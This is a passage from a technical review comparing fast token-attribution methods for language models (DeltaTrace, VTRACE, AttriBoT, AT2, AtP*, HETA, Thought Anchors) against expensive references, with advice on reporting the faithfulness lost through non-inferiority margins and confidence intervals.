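DeltaTrace begins by running the model twice with the same response. One run uses the original prompt, and the other replaces all the prompt tokens under study with end-of-sequence tokens. The difference between the response's log-probabilities in the two runs is the total to be explained:

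$$\Delta F = F(x_1; y) - F(x_0; y)$$

Here $x_1$ is the original prompt, $x_0$ is the masked prompt, *y* is the response and *F* is the response's log-probability. DeltaTrace works backward through the model and divides $\Delta F$ among the masked tokens, giving them signed scores that add up to exactly $\Delta F$.

Ordinary gradients can't guarantee this, because they measure the effect of a tiny change and masking a prompt makes a large one. Suppose one step in a model squares its input, and the input is 1 in the masked run and 3 in the original. The output rises from 1 to 9, a change of 8. The gradient at 3 is 6, so multiplying it by the input change of 2 predicts an output change of 12. DeltaTrace uses the slope of the straight line between the two points, which is 4 and gives the correct change of 8.

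Attention needs another rule because the attention weight and the vector it multiplies can both change. Suppose a weight rises from 0.2 to 0.6 while a value rises from 1 to 5. Their product rises from 0.2 to 3.0, a change of 2.8. DeltaTrace multiplies the change in each factor by the average of the other. The value's share is its change of 4 times the average weight of 0.4, or 1.6. The weight's share is its change of 0.4 times the average value of 3, or 1.2. The two shares add up to 2.8. DeltaTrace uses a similar rule for normalization. Proximity scores hold the attention weights and normalization factors fixed, so the exhaustive rollout misses the effects of changes in them, which DeltaTrace includes.

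The method also doesn't need hops. Its target is the whole response, including the reasoning, so it measures the effect of the prompt on the reasoning directly. Liang and colleagues ran it on the MoreHopQA examples that Pan and colleagues had released, using the stored responses from the same Qwen model. They report one set of results for all 95 examples and another from a development test on the first eight:

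| Method | MoreHopQA examples | RISE | MAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive rollout (Pan and colleagues) | 100 reported | 0.116 | 0.193 |
| FlashTrace | 95 | 0.1281 | 0.2049 |
| DeltaTrace | 95 | 0.0703 | 0.1546 |
| FlashTrace | first 8 | 0.1111 | 0.1969 |
| DeltaTrace | first 8 | 0.0585 | 0.1173 |

The eight-example scores shouldn't be compared with the rollout's. On RISE, that comparison would make FlashTrace look better than the rollout (0.111 against 0.116), although FlashTrace scored 0.128 on the full set. The 0.017 difference between FlashTrace's two scores comes only from the choice of questions, and it is larger than the disputed 0.012 gap between FlashTrace and the rollout.

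Other results from the development test also changed. On a retrieval task with two queries, DeltaTrace recovered 78% of the evidence and FlashTrace 56% over eight examples, but over all 100 examples they recovered 67% and 46%. With the newer Qwen3.5 9B, FlashTrace's lead on RISE for that task shrank from 0.017 to 0.001.

On the 95 examples, DeltaTrace's RISE is 0.046 lower than the rollout's and its MAS is 0.038 lower. Liang and colleagues didn't run the rollout, so this comparison combines results from two papers. FlashTrace's scores link the two sets of results because they agree to three decimal places across the papers. The five examples missing from the release are very unlikely to explain the gap. For the rollout's RISE on the other 95 to equal DeltaTrace's, its average on those five would have had to be about 0.98.

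More seriously, the test suits DeltaTrace unusually well. Liang and colleagues used end-of-sequence tokens both to compute the attributions and to test them. DeltaTrace also explains the log-probability of the full response, which the test measures. The rollout starts from the answer alone, so part of its disadvantage may come from explaining a different target. A researcher could check this by giving the rollout the whole response as its target, or by testing both methods with a different mask and measuring only the answer's probability.

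Individual token scores can also be wrong even when they add up to the correct total. For example, when a prompt states a fact twice, DeltaTrace has to assign each copy a share of the joint effect of masking both, and its rules for doing so are partly a convention.

Recovery rates offer a check that doesn't depend on masking during the test. On the four variable-tracking tasks, where DeltaTrace explained only the answer tokens, it recovered 88% of the evidence, compared with 79% for IFR and 77% for FlashTrace with three hops. On HotpotQA, Liang and colleagues counted the examples in which a method's top-ranked sentences included every supporting fact. DeltaTrace and IFR each succeeded on 41 of 48, AttnLRP on 42 and FlashTrace on 36. So DeltaTrace's advantage over FlashTrace extends beyond deletion tests, but simpler methods can do just as well on some tasks.

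Its deletion results also vary by task. DeltaTrace had the lowest RISE on 10 of 13 tasks and the lowest MAS on 11. Its largest improvement over FlashTrace was on MATH, where RISE fell from 0.349 to 0.232. But FlashTrace had a lower RISE on all three tasks that asked for several separate items. With eight queries, FlashTrace's RISE was 0.352 and DeltaTrace's was 0.429, even though DeltaTrace recovered more of the planted evidence. So a method can find more of that evidence and still do worse when the rest of its ranking is tested.

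Even with these reservations, the MoreHopQA results make it hard to treat the rollout as an upper bound on faithfulness. DeltaTrace scored substantially better than the rollout on the same kind of test, and the gap between them was almost four times the gap between the rollout and FlashTrace. DeltaTrace also doesn't appear to need more time than FlashTrace. Over 16 short examples on the same hardware, DeltaTrace took 11.40 seconds and peaked at 18.76 gigabytes of memory, while FlashTrace took 12.16 seconds and peaked at 21.49 gigabytes. Comparing FlashTrace with the rollout is still useful for judging how much faithfulness merging loses, but a small loss doesn't show how close FlashTrace is to the best attribution available.

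### VTRACE and the cost of tracing every route

Yuan and colleagues published VTRACE in September 2026 for models that read images as well as text. It raises a different question about the comparison, which is whether tracing every route has to be slow.

VTRACE builds one table of scores between all pairs of tokens, then sums every route through it with the same kind of matrix inverse as the exhaustive rollout. Moving from one target span to all generated tokens raised its runtime only from 0.24 to 0.26 seconds. Part of the reason is probably that it scores each pair with a dot product between the source's contribution and the update at the receiving token, which a graphics processor can compute for all pairs at once as a matrix multiplication. The proximity score needs a separate sum of absolute values for each pair, which can't be reduced to a matrix multiplication.

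If such scores work equally well on text, researchers may not need to merge tokens to save time. But the total work still grows with the square of the text's length, and Yuan and colleagues limited responses to 2,048 tokens. They didn't test VTRACE on text-only models or compare it with the exhaustive rollout.

They did compare it with IFR and FlashTrace on six visual reasoning benchmarks, using Qwen3-VL 8B. In one version of the test they masked only image patches, and in the other they masked image patches and prompt text in a single ranking. Averaging their deletion scores over the six benchmarks gives:

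| Method | RISE, image only | RISE, image and text | MAS, image and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFR | 0.389 | 0.249 | 0.404 |
| FlashTrace | 0.382 | 0.224 | 0.360 |
| VTRACE | 0.338 | 0.182 | 0.250 |

These scores can't be compared with those from MoreHopQA, because Yuan and colleagues blurred image patches instead of masking words and measured average probability per token instead of total log-probability. The scores still provide independent evidence that FlashTrace improves on IFR. FlashTrace had a lower RISE on all six benchmarks with image and text together. With images alone, it did better on five and worse by 0.004 on the sixth, so most of its advantage came from ranking text or from balancing text against images.

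VTRACE did better than both on every benchmark. Some of its lead in the combined ranking comes from an extra step that masks the image, the text and then both, and uses the effects to weight the image against the text. This step resembles the deletion test, so it may give VTRACE an advantage there. But it doesn't change the order of the image patches, and VTRACE also led when only those were masked.

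Longer routes helped VTRACE, whereas extra hops slightly worsened FlashTrace's ranking on MoreHopQA. Yuan and colleagues found that direct links gave the image only 0.7% of the credit for an answer. Routes of up to two links raised this to 1.6%, routes of up to eight links to 6.2%, and all routes together to 8.5%. Including longer routes also improved the deletion scores. VTRACE keeps the reasoning tokens separate, so these results are consistent with the idea that FlashTrace gains so little from its hops because it merges them. But the tasks and scoring rules also differ, and either could account for the contrast.

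When Yuan and colleagues added path-summing to IFR, it worked best overall if they multiplied a route's credit by about 0.5 for each link, which gives long routes much less weight. VTRACE's own scores needed no such reduction. Path-summing and the rollout rescale their tables differently, so the 0.5 factor can't be applied directly to the rollout on MoreHopQA. But the result suggests that giving every route its full weight, as the rollout does, may not be the most faithful way to chain IFR scores.

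## What other approximations lose against ablation and resampling

The rollout and competing methods mostly score a single fixed text. Other researchers measure effects more directly by removing part of the context, swapping a value inside the model or having the model write its reasoning again, then recording what changes. This takes many more runs of the model, so researchers have looked for ways to skip most of those runs. They have reported the resulting loss of faithfulness in very different ways.

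### Leave-one-out and AttriBoT

Leave-one-out removes one piece of the context at a time and measures how much less likely the original response becomes. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, write the score of a piece $s_i$ as

$$\tau_i = \log p(R \mid Q, C) - \log p(R \mid Q, C \setminus \{s_i\})$$

where *R* is the response, *Q* the question and *C* the context. A context of 40 sentences takes 40 runs on top of the one that produced the response. Liu and colleagues wanted these scores for two large models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. They tested several shortcuts on about 1,000 questions from each of three datasets in which the context contains the answer.

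The safest shortcut is caching. Removing sentence 30 doesn't affect how the model processes the first 29, so the software can store that work and reuse it. In theory this halves the computation, but it made attribution only 1.6 times as fast. The scores changed only because of rounding errors.

Hierarchical search loses more. It removes each paragraph in turn, keeps the ones that mattered most, and then removes single sentences from this shortened context. In a context of 40 sentences, leaving out each sentence in turn means processing 39 sentences 40 times, or 1,560 in all. If those sentences form ten paragraphs of four, hierarchical search first processes 36 sentences ten times. If it keeps two paragraphs, it then processes seven sentences eight times. That makes 416 in all, so it needs a little over a quarter of the computation.

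The search relies on a paragraph's score being close to the sum of its sentences' scores. On HotpotQA the correlation between the two was 0.97. The assumption fails when a paragraph states the same fact in two sentences, because removing either sentence leaves the other copy in place, while removing the whole paragraph takes out both.

If a fact appears in two paragraphs and the search discards one copy, the remaining copy gets a high score, whereas exact leave-one-out would give it a low one. The high score is less faithful to leave-one-out but arguably more useful. Liu and colleagues recommend removing duplicates from the context before attribution.

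A third way to save time is to have the large model write the response and a smaller model from the same family calculate how the response's probability changes. On HotpotQA, the scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.88 for a 1-billion-parameter model. Small models from a different family worked somewhat less well.

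These correlations may overstate the agreement. Usually only a few sentences matter to an answer, so two models can produce highly correlated scores by agreeing on one or two large values, even if they rank everything else differently. To check whether the shortcuts found the sentences that mattered, Liu and colleagues also used a statistical test to pick out unusually high scores from the large model, then measured how near the top each shortcut ranked those sentences.

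Their measure, mean average precision, averages the precision at each important sentence. If the important sentences are ranked first and fourth, the precision is 1/1 at the first and 2/4 at the fourth, for an average of 0.75. A perfect ranking scores 1.

The small model can also act as a filter, selecting the most promising sentences so that the large model scores only those. When the 8-billion-parameter model kept ten sentences, they included 85% of the ones that mattered to the large model. The other 15% could not be recovered, because the large model never scored them. HotpotQA contexts average about 41 sentences, so the filter discarded roughly three quarters of the text.

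Combining AttriBoT's shortcuts made attribution more than 300 times as fast as it was without them, and 30 times as fast as generating the response. Liu and colleagues describe the result as "more faithful" to leave-one-out than earlier methods, but that comparison doesn't show how much the combination loses against leave-one-out itself. They show that loss in charts of precision against computing time. The Qwen model was an exception, as plain attention weights did better than AttriBoT's shortcuts in similar computing time.

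The loss that Liu and colleagues quantify is measured against sentences that people had marked as important. At a 300-fold speedup, mean average precision against these human labels was 10% lower than for exact leave-one-out. Liu and colleagues also report that their shortcuts stayed closer to the human labels than to the large model's own scores, so the loss against those scores, which are the actual reference, was presumably more than 10%.

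### AT2 and the phrase "on par"

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) spreads the computation for ablation over many prompts. Its reference method starts from scratch on each prompt. It removes a random half of the sources (sentences or tokens), records the probability of the response, and repeats this 32 to 256 times. It then fits a score to each source so that the sum of the remaining sources' scores best predicts the probability.

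Their faster method, AT2, predicts these effects from attention weights. Averaging the weights over all heads is unreliable, because some heads attend to relevant text and others don't. AT2 therefore learns a coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ for each head *h* in each layer $\ell$ and scores a source *s* as

$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{\ell, h} \theta_{\ell h}\, \text{Attn}_{\ell h}(s)$$

where $\text{Attn}_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that the head pays to the source, averaged over the response. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads needs only 1,024 coefficients, and the same ones apply to every new prompt.

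Learning AT2's coefficients took 32 ablations on each of 2,000 examples, or about 64,000 runs of the model. After that, scoring a new response took less than half the time of one run. Including training, AT2 takes less compute than running 32 fresh ablations per prompt after about 2,000 prompts, or after about 250 prompts if the alternative is 256 ablations each. Coefficients learned from general examples worked about as well as those learned from the task itself, so one round of training can cover many uses.

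Cohen-Wang and colleagues write that AT2 "reliably performs on par with approaches that involve many ablations". They tested it on 400 examples from each of six datasets, using two measures. One is the drop in the response's log-probability after removing the five highest-scored sources. The other, the linear datamodeling score, is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual probabilities after removing many random sets of sources.

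The scores behind "on par" appear only in charts, with no values or intervals in the text. A reader can see that AT2 did much better than averaged attention, but can't calculate the loss against ablation or tell whether it is larger than chance variation.

The number of ablations in the reference also matters. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested 32, 64, 128 and 256, and write that ablation methods need at least 32 to perform similarly to AT2. If the sources are 500 separate tokens, 32 ablations give only 32 measurements for 500 scores. Estimating them requires assuming that most of the scores are zero, so the reference is itself a rough approximation. Matching it is much easier than matching 256 ablations, and matching 256 still isn't the same as matching the results of removing each token in turn.

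Cohen-Wang and colleagues used attribution scores to remove irrelevant passages from HotpotQA prompts and had the model answer again. The answers improved more with AT2 than with 32 ablations per prompt, which suggests that the smaller reference is rough. A method that has learned from thousands of examples can evidently do better than a noisy estimate made from a single example, even though its training data came from ablations.

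AT2 and its reference didn't always highlight the same sentences. One example was a question about whether the Israeli government favours democracy in the Middle East. The reference, which used 256 ablations, highlighted two sentences of the model's reasoning. AT2 highlighted those two and three more. This is only one example, but a user relying on AT2 would have concluded that five sentences mattered rather than two.

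Cohen-Wang and colleagues name two reasons why AT2 can miss an effect. AT2 adds up separate contributions, so it can't represent sources that matter only in combination. And attention helps the model score several possible next tokens, so a head may attend to text that supports "dog" even when the model writes "cat".

### A gradient shortcut with known misses

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) handled the losses of a fast method more systematically in *AtP\**. They measure the fast method against activation patching, which copies one internal value from a run on one prompt into a run on another and records how the output changes. Activation patching scores model components, such as attention heads, rather than tokens, but like leave-one-out it needs a separate run for each item it scores.

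Attribution patching estimates all these effects from a gradient. If a component has the value *a* in one run and *a′* in the other, and *F* is the output of interest, the estimate is

$$\text{effect} \approx (a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial a}$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of every component. The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly, and Kramár and colleagues identified two situations in which this assumption hides important components.

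In one case, attention is saturated. Suppose a head compares two tokens whose scores before normalization are 10 and 0, so the first gets an attention weight of 0.99995. If patching lowers the 10 to 0, the weight falls to 0.5. But near 10 the weight barely changes with the score, so the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.00045, about a thousandth of the true change. Kramár and colleagues fix this by recalculating the attention weights after each change to a head's inputs.

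In the other, a component has opposite effects along different routes. Suppose it raises the output by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.1. If the gradient underestimates the direct effect by a tenth, the two parts cancel and the component appears to do nothing. Repeating the backward pass while blocking different layers in turn keeps the two parts from always cancelling.

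The method can still miss effects after these changes, so Kramár and colleagues also provide a way to bound the probability that large effects remain undetected. Users can't get such a bound from an average score.

A similar check would work for token attribution. A researcher could take the tokens that a fast method ranks low, pick 59 at random, and remove each one in turn. If none has a large effect, the researcher can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the low-ranked tokens do, because $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05. With 900 low-ranked tokens, up to 44 could still have large effects. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 removals, which is a lot for one prompt but manageable if the sample is spread over a dataset.

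### HETA and its cheaper variants

A gradient can be zero even when a token matters. If an output equals $x^2$ and *x* is 0, the slope is zero, yet moving *x* to 3 raises the output to 9. The second derivative, which measures curvature, does detect this. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, therefore combine curvature with two other signals:

$$\text{score}_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$$

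$M_i$ is token *i*'s share of the attention-based flow to the target token. $S_i$ measures curvature, and $I_i$ measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change when token *i* is masked. The weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ both default to 0.5.

Curvature takes the most compute to calculate. The Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives, has a row and a column for every entry of every token's vector, so 512 tokens with 4,096 entries each produce more than 4 trillion numbers. Even the full version of HETA therefore estimates curvature from random probes, so the reference is itself an approximation.

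Pramanik and colleagues report the cost and quality of several cheaper variants. They measure quality with AOPC, the average fall in the output's probability during a deletion test, so higher is better. For GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they give these results for 1,000 texts of 1,024 tokens:

| Variant | What it does | Time (seconds) | Peak memory (GB) | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full HETA | Estimates curvature in every layer | 455 | 53.2 | 0.61 |
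| Low rank | Keeps the 64 strongest directions of curvature | 330 | 41.6 | 0.59 |
| Fewer layers | Measures curvature in four layers | 305 | 39.9 | 0.57 |
| Windows | Splits the text into overlapping 512-token pieces | 295 | 34.1 | 0.55 |
| Low rank and windows | Combines the two | 245 | 31.7 | 0.58 |

This is more useful than a statement that the variants match. The low-rank version saves 27% of the time for a loss of 0.02, and measuring curvature in fewer layers saves another 25 seconds for another 0.02, so a reader with limited time can choose a row. Pramanik and colleagues also write that the combined version "closely matches" full HETA, and readers can check that description against the numbers.

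The table's scores are more precise than the experiments support. Pramanik and colleagues ran each variant three times and state only that the standard deviation was below 0.04, which is twice the difference between some neighbouring rows. The combined version also scored higher than windows alone, although it adds a second approximation. Perhaps the low-rank step removes noise, but the result also shows that AOPC doesn't measure distance from full HETA, since a variant can be further from full HETA and still score better.

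Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. Another table gives the same times and AOPC scores for the first three variants, even though its texts are half as long, at 512 tokens, and its version with fewer layers uses six layers instead of four. The results for 2,048 tokens also differ between two tables. The combined version loses 0.03 in one, from 0.58 to 0.55, and 0.01 in the other, from 0.60 to 0.59. A reader could reasonably call a loss of 0.01 a match but a loss of 0.03 a noticeable decline.

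Pramanik and colleagues report that, across four models, the combined version "recovers 92%–96%" of full HETA's quality. The loss is larger than it sounds because much of the quality doesn't depend on second derivatives. In the 512-token test, a version that replaced them with squared gradients scored 0.52 in 240 seconds, which is 85% of the full score.

Such percentages also depend on the scale. FlashTrace's RISE score was 10% worse than the rollout's, but if both curves start at 1, the same difference means that FlashTrace's AOPC was 98.6% of the rollout's.

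The 92–96% range also covers a second measure, Dependent Sentence Attribution, which subtracts the share of attribution on unrelated text from the share on relevant evidence. The shares sum to one, so the result can't be greater than 1, yet full HETA scores 4.70 on GPT-J. The published numbers must use some other scale, and until that scale is clearly defined, it is hard to know what keeping 96% of the score means.

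Pramanik and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the error in each token's score, with separate terms for the curvature that the low-rank version discards and the text that the windows cut off. Such a limit would be valuable because it applies to individual tokens, not to an average. But the curvature term appears to contain a mistake. Converting between their two measures of a matrix's size requires multiplying by the square root of its number of entries. The matrix for one token has *d* rows and *Td* columns, where *T* is the number of tokens and *d* the length of each vector, so the factor should be $d\sqrt{T}$, but they use $\sqrt{d}$. With 1,024 tokens and vectors of 4,096 entries, the correct factor is 131,072 instead of 64, which makes this part of the guarantee about 2,000 times weaker.

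### Resampling the reasoning

Resampling shows what the model would have written without a sentence, which removing the sentence from finished reasoning can't show, because the model continues from that point and may reach a different answer. *Thought Anchors* uses resampling as its main measure of a sentence's importance. For each sentence, it generates 100 continuations with the sentence in place and 100 without it. It discards continuations whose replacement sentence means nearly the same as the original, then compares the two sets of final answers using KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ.

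They applied this to 20 pieces of reasoning by a 14-billion-parameter model on difficult mathematics problems. The pieces averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. Generating 100 continuations from the start of every sentence means about 14,000 continuations per piece. If each continuation was as long as the text it replaced, the model generated about 30 million tokens per piece.

Stopping the model after each sentence and making it answer at once saves time by skipping the rest of the reasoning, but it changed which sentences seemed most important. Sentences that carried out calculations ranked highest by this measure, while full continuations gave more importance to sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work.

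For example, one problem was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until it proposed, in sentence 13, converting the number to decimal first. Accuracy rose sharply at that sentence when the model wrote full continuations. When it had to answer immediately, it hadn't yet done the conversion, so the sentence seemed to make no difference.

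*Thought Anchors* also compares resampling with two measures that don't generate new text. One scores each sentence by how much attention it receives from "receiver heads", which are attention heads that focus on a few earlier sentences. The other hides one sentence at a time from all later tokens and measures how much the model's predictions change. This second measure takes about one run per sentence, or 144 for an average problem.

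| Measure compared with resampling | Rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Attention from receiver heads | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
| Hiding a sentence | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.27 |
| Hiding a sentence, for pairs fewer than five sentences apart | 0.34 | 0.27 to 0.40 |

The intervals exclude zero, and hiding sentences gave a positive correlation in 19 of the 20 cases, so the measures share some information. But a correlation of 0.2 is far too low for either to replace resampling. Many sentences that one measure ranks near the top will rank near the bottom on the other.

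The researchers call the correlations for hiding sentences "substantial", partly because the two measures aren't supposed to be identical. Hiding a sentence captures its direct effect on later text, while resampling also captures its indirect effects. This would explain why the measures agree better for sentences that are close together. The researchers also note that resampling scores contain random error.

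However, random error can't explain most of the gap. Noise in one measure multiplies a correlation by the square root of that measure's reliability, the share of its variation that isn't noise. A true correlation of 0.9 would appear as 0.2 only if the resampling scores had a reliability of about 5%. A researcher can check their reliability by splitting the continuations into two halves, calculating the scores from each, and comparing them.

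The correlation for receiver heads may even be too high. *Thought Anchors* acknowledges that a sentence's position affects its receiver-head score. If position also affects its resampling score, the two scores will correlate even if the heads don't identify important sentences. Hiding sentences has a different weakness, since the model never encountered such gaps in training.

### When removed content comes back

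Resampling can also underestimate a sentence's importance. If it removes a plan, the model may write the same plan again a few sentences later. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues examined this problem in *Thought Branches* (2025), a follow-up to *Thought Anchors*. Replacing the sentence with one that has a different meaning doesn't solve it, because that changes only the next sentence and not the ones after it.

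The effect on the scores can be large. Suppose a model answers correctly 80% of the time with a certain plan and 30% of the time without it. If the plan reappears in 90 of 100 continuations after it is removed, the average accuracy is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75%. The measured effect of the plan is then 5 percentage points, although its actual effect is 50.

Macar and colleagues therefore resample repeatedly whenever similar content reappears, until it no longer returns. They call a sentence resilient if it takes many attempts to remove. Important planning statements tended to be resilient, and fully removing them had large effects. A single round of resampling would have made them look less important than they were.

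A drawback of the correction is that continuations in which the plan never returns may be unusual in other ways. If the plan fails to return mainly when the model's reasoning is already confused, the corrected score will include the effect of that confusion. Researchers can reduce this problem by reporting scores with and without the correction, along with how often the plan returned.

When uncorrected resampling is the reference, a fast method that correctly gives high scores to resilient plans will disagree with it, and the disagreement will count as the fast method's error. The low correlations in *Thought Anchors* could partly result from the reference scoring such plans too low, though nobody has measured how much.

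### The trade-offs side by side

The wording in these papers doesn't reliably indicate the size of the loss. "On par" is not supported by a printed score, and "substantial" describes a correlation of 0.20. HETA's "slight drop" is the easiest to check because the scores and running times are in the same table. The savings below aren't directly comparable, since some are measured in computation and others in time.

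| Expensive reference | Shortcut | What it skips | Saving | Reported loss | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out with a 70B model | Caching | Repeated work on unchanged text | 1.6 times as fast | Rounding errors | "effectively lossless" |
| Leave-one-out with a 70B model | Hierarchical search | Sentences in low-scoring paragraphs | 3.75 times less computation in the 40-sentence example | Paragraph scores correlate at 0.97 with summed sentence scores | "well-approximated" |
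| Leave-one-out with a 70B model | 8B or 1B model | Ablation runs of the large model | About 9 or 70 times less computation in theory | Correlation of 0.94 or 0.88 | "well-approximated" |
| Leave-one-out with a 70B model | AttriBoT's shortcuts combined | Most runs of the large model | Over 300 times as fast | Precision against human labels 10% lower | "more faithful" than earlier methods |
| 32 to 256 ablations per prompt | AT2 | New ablations for each prompt | Less than half a run per response, after 64,000 training runs | Shown only in charts | "on par" |
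| Activation patching | AtP\* | A separate run for each component | A limited number of passes for all components | Missed effects, with a bound on their probability | "false negatives" |
| Full HETA, GPT-J | Low rank | Weaker directions of curvature | 27% less time | AOPC falls from 0.61 to 0.59 | "slight drop" |
| Full HETA, GPT-J | Low rank and windows | Weaker curvature and links between distant tokens | 46% less time | AOPC falls from 0.61 to 0.58 | "closely matches" |
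| 100 continuations per sentence | Receiver heads | All new continuations | One run instead of about 14,000 continuations | Rank correlation of 0.22 | "complementary" |
| 100 continuations per sentence | Hiding a sentence | All new continuations | About 144 runs instead of 14,000 continuations | Rank correlation of 0.20 | "substantial" |

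## How to report the gap

Authors can avoid vague words such as "matches" by deciding what they want to claim and how large a loss they would accept before they run the comparison. The rest is mostly arithmetic, but it requires both methods' scores for every question, not just their averages.

### Choosing the claim

A comparison with the exhaustive rollout can support several claims. Most depend on the confidence interval for the average loss, the range of losses reasonably compatible with the data. Some also need a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss the authors decided in advance to accept.

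| Claim | What the results must show |
|---|---|
| The fast method is better | The whole interval favours the fast method |
| The methods are equivalent | The interval excludes gains and losses as large as the margin |
| The fast method is non-inferior | The interval excludes losses as large as the margin |
| The fast method offers a trade-off | The size of the loss and the size of the saving, each with its uncertainty |

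Non-inferiority usually fits a fast attribution method best, because nobody would object if it were also more faithful than the rollout. Equivalence is stricter, since a method would also fail by being much better. It suits cases where scores from the two methods have to be interchangeable, such as when an auditor switches methods halfway through a project and doesn't want the scores to shift in either direction.

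Authors can report the trade-off between speed and faithfulness even if they never set a margin for acceptable loss or the loss is larger than they hoped. Readers can then decide whether the speedup is worth the loss.

Authors should also choose the main measure in advance. If tests on three independent measures each have a 5% chance of wrongly passing a method that is just bad enough to fail them all, the method has a 14% chance of passing at least one. Requiring it to pass all three avoids this problem.

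### Setting the margin

Researchers need to choose the margin before they measure the loss, and give a reason for it that other people can check. Someone who has already seen a loss of 0.012 can make the method pass by choosing a margin of 0.015, or fail by choosing 0.010.

How much faithfulness people will give up for speed may depend on how they use the scores. If the published times are per question, attributing 10,000 answers would take about 31 hours with the rollout and two hours with FlashTrace. A team looking for broad patterns might accept a fairly large loss of faithfulness to save 29 hours. A lawyer checking which clause of a contract an answer relied on would save only ten seconds, and might accept almost no loss.

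A margin can also come from the preserved fraction, the share of the reference method's gain over a simpler baseline that the fast method keeps. For scores where lower is better, it is

$$\text{preserved fraction} = \frac{\text{baseline} - \text{fast}}{\text{baseline} - \text{reference}}$$

On MoreHopQA, IFR scored 0.146 on RISE, FlashTrace 0.128 and the rollout 0.116. The rollout improved on IFR by 0.030 and FlashTrace by 0.018, or 60% as much. On MAS, IFR scored 0.228. The rollout improved on that by 0.035 and FlashTrace by 0.023, or 66% as much.

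The preserved fraction can describe the gap better than "10% worse", because that percentage depends on how the researchers calculated the scores. The same loss can appear as 10%, 13% or 1.4%, depending on whether the scores include the deletion test's fixed 0.025 and whether they measure the probability left or the probability lost. The preserved fraction is 60% in all three cases, because adding the same amount to every score, or subtracting every score from 1, doesn't change the ratio of the differences. Unlike "10% worse", it also shows how much of the benefit requires the slower method.

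The choice of baseline matters a great deal, as the other MoreHopQA scores that Pan and colleagues report show:

| Baseline | Preserved fraction, RISE | Preserved fraction, MAS |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 93% | 95% |
| Perturbation | 91% | 92% |
| IFR | 60% | 66% |
| FlashTrace without hops | −9% | 25% |

A weak baseline makes almost any method look close to the rollout. IFR is the natural baseline here because the rollout chains IFR scores, so the gain over IFR comes from the extra computation. Using FlashTrace without hops as the baseline shows only how much of the remaining gain comes from FlashTrace's reasoning hop. The negative value means the hop made RISE slightly worse.

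The fraction becomes unstable when the reference is hardly better than the baseline, because its denominator is then close to zero. The rollout's RISE is only 0.011 better than that of FlashTrace without hops, so shrinking that difference by 0.005 would nearly double the fraction, and widening it by 0.005 would cut the fraction by almost a third. If the reference is no better than the baseline, there is no gain to preserve and authors shouldn't report the fraction.

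For the same reason, researchers should average the scores before dividing. Suppose the baseline, rollout and fast method score 0.200, 0.100 and 0.120 on one question, and 0.101, 0.100 and 0.120 on another. The preserved fractions are 80% and −1,900%, which average to −910%. Averaging the scores first gives 60%. To find a 90% interval, researchers can use a bootstrap. They repeatedly draw questions at random with replacement, keep each question's three scores together, and recalculate the fraction each time. The middle 90% of the results form the interval.

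Preserving at least half of the rollout's 0.030 gain would allow a loss of up to 0.015 on RISE. Nobody set this margin before the MoreHopQA experiment, so it is only an illustration. *7 questions ask when evaluating noninferiority trial* describes a similar but stricter rule in the RE-LY trial, which compared dabigatran with warfarin for preventing strokes. The trial's margin was meant to preserve at least half of warfarin's effect, estimated at the lower end of its confidence interval.

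The stricter rule could change the conclusion about FlashTrace. Pan and colleagues did not report the spread of the rollout's gain. If its standard deviation were 0.05 across 100 questions, the 95% interval for the gain would run from 0.020 to 0.040. The margin would be half of the lower end, or 0.010, and FlashTrace's average loss of 0.012 would exceed it.

### The objection that margins are arbitrary

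Researchers often choose margins without giving a reason. Aberegg, Hersh and Samore (2017), in *Empirical Consequences of Current Recommendations for the Design and Interpretation of Noninferiority*, examined 163 medical trials from five leading journals. The researchers gave no justification for the margin in 58% of the trials, and a reader could have reproduced it in only 25%. Margins set as a difference in the proportion of patients with some outcome ranged from 0.4 to 25 percentage points.

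Anyone who writes that two methods match has judged that the difference is small enough, so leaving out the margin doesn't make the claim less arbitrary. Publishing the margin lets readers dispute it, and publishing the interval lets them apply a different margin. If the interval for the loss runs from 0.010 to 0.014, a reader who would accept a loss of 0.015 can accept the approximation, while one who would accept only 0.008 can reject it.

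Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, suggests that researchers with no theoretical or practical basis for a margin can use the smallest difference their sample could reliably rule out. With 100 questions, a standard deviation of 0.05 and no true difference, a study has an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within about 0.015. With a standard deviation of 0.10, the bound grows to 0.029, nearly as large as the rollout's whole gain over IFR. Such a bound shows what the experiment could detect, but Lakens cautions that it can't show that a smaller difference is unimportant to everyone.

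A more serious problem is that a margin can hide a loss. Aberegg and colleagues describe a trial that compared antibiotics with surgery for appendicitis, with a margin of 24 percentage points. Treatment failed 27 points more often with antibiotics, with a 95% interval of about 22 to 33. The antibiotics clearly did worse, but under CONSORT, a widely used set of reporting guidelines for medical trials, this result counts as inconclusive because the true difference could be smaller than the margin. Researchers can avoid hiding the loss by comparing the interval with both zero and the margin, and reporting both results.

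### Scoring both methods on the same questions

Some questions produce high RISE scores whatever the attribution method, because the model can answer them without most of the prompt. Testing both methods on the same questions, with the same stored responses and mask token, removes much of this variation. For each question, the researcher subtracts the rollout's score from the fast method's, so a positive difference means the fast method was less faithful. The researcher then averages the differences across questions.

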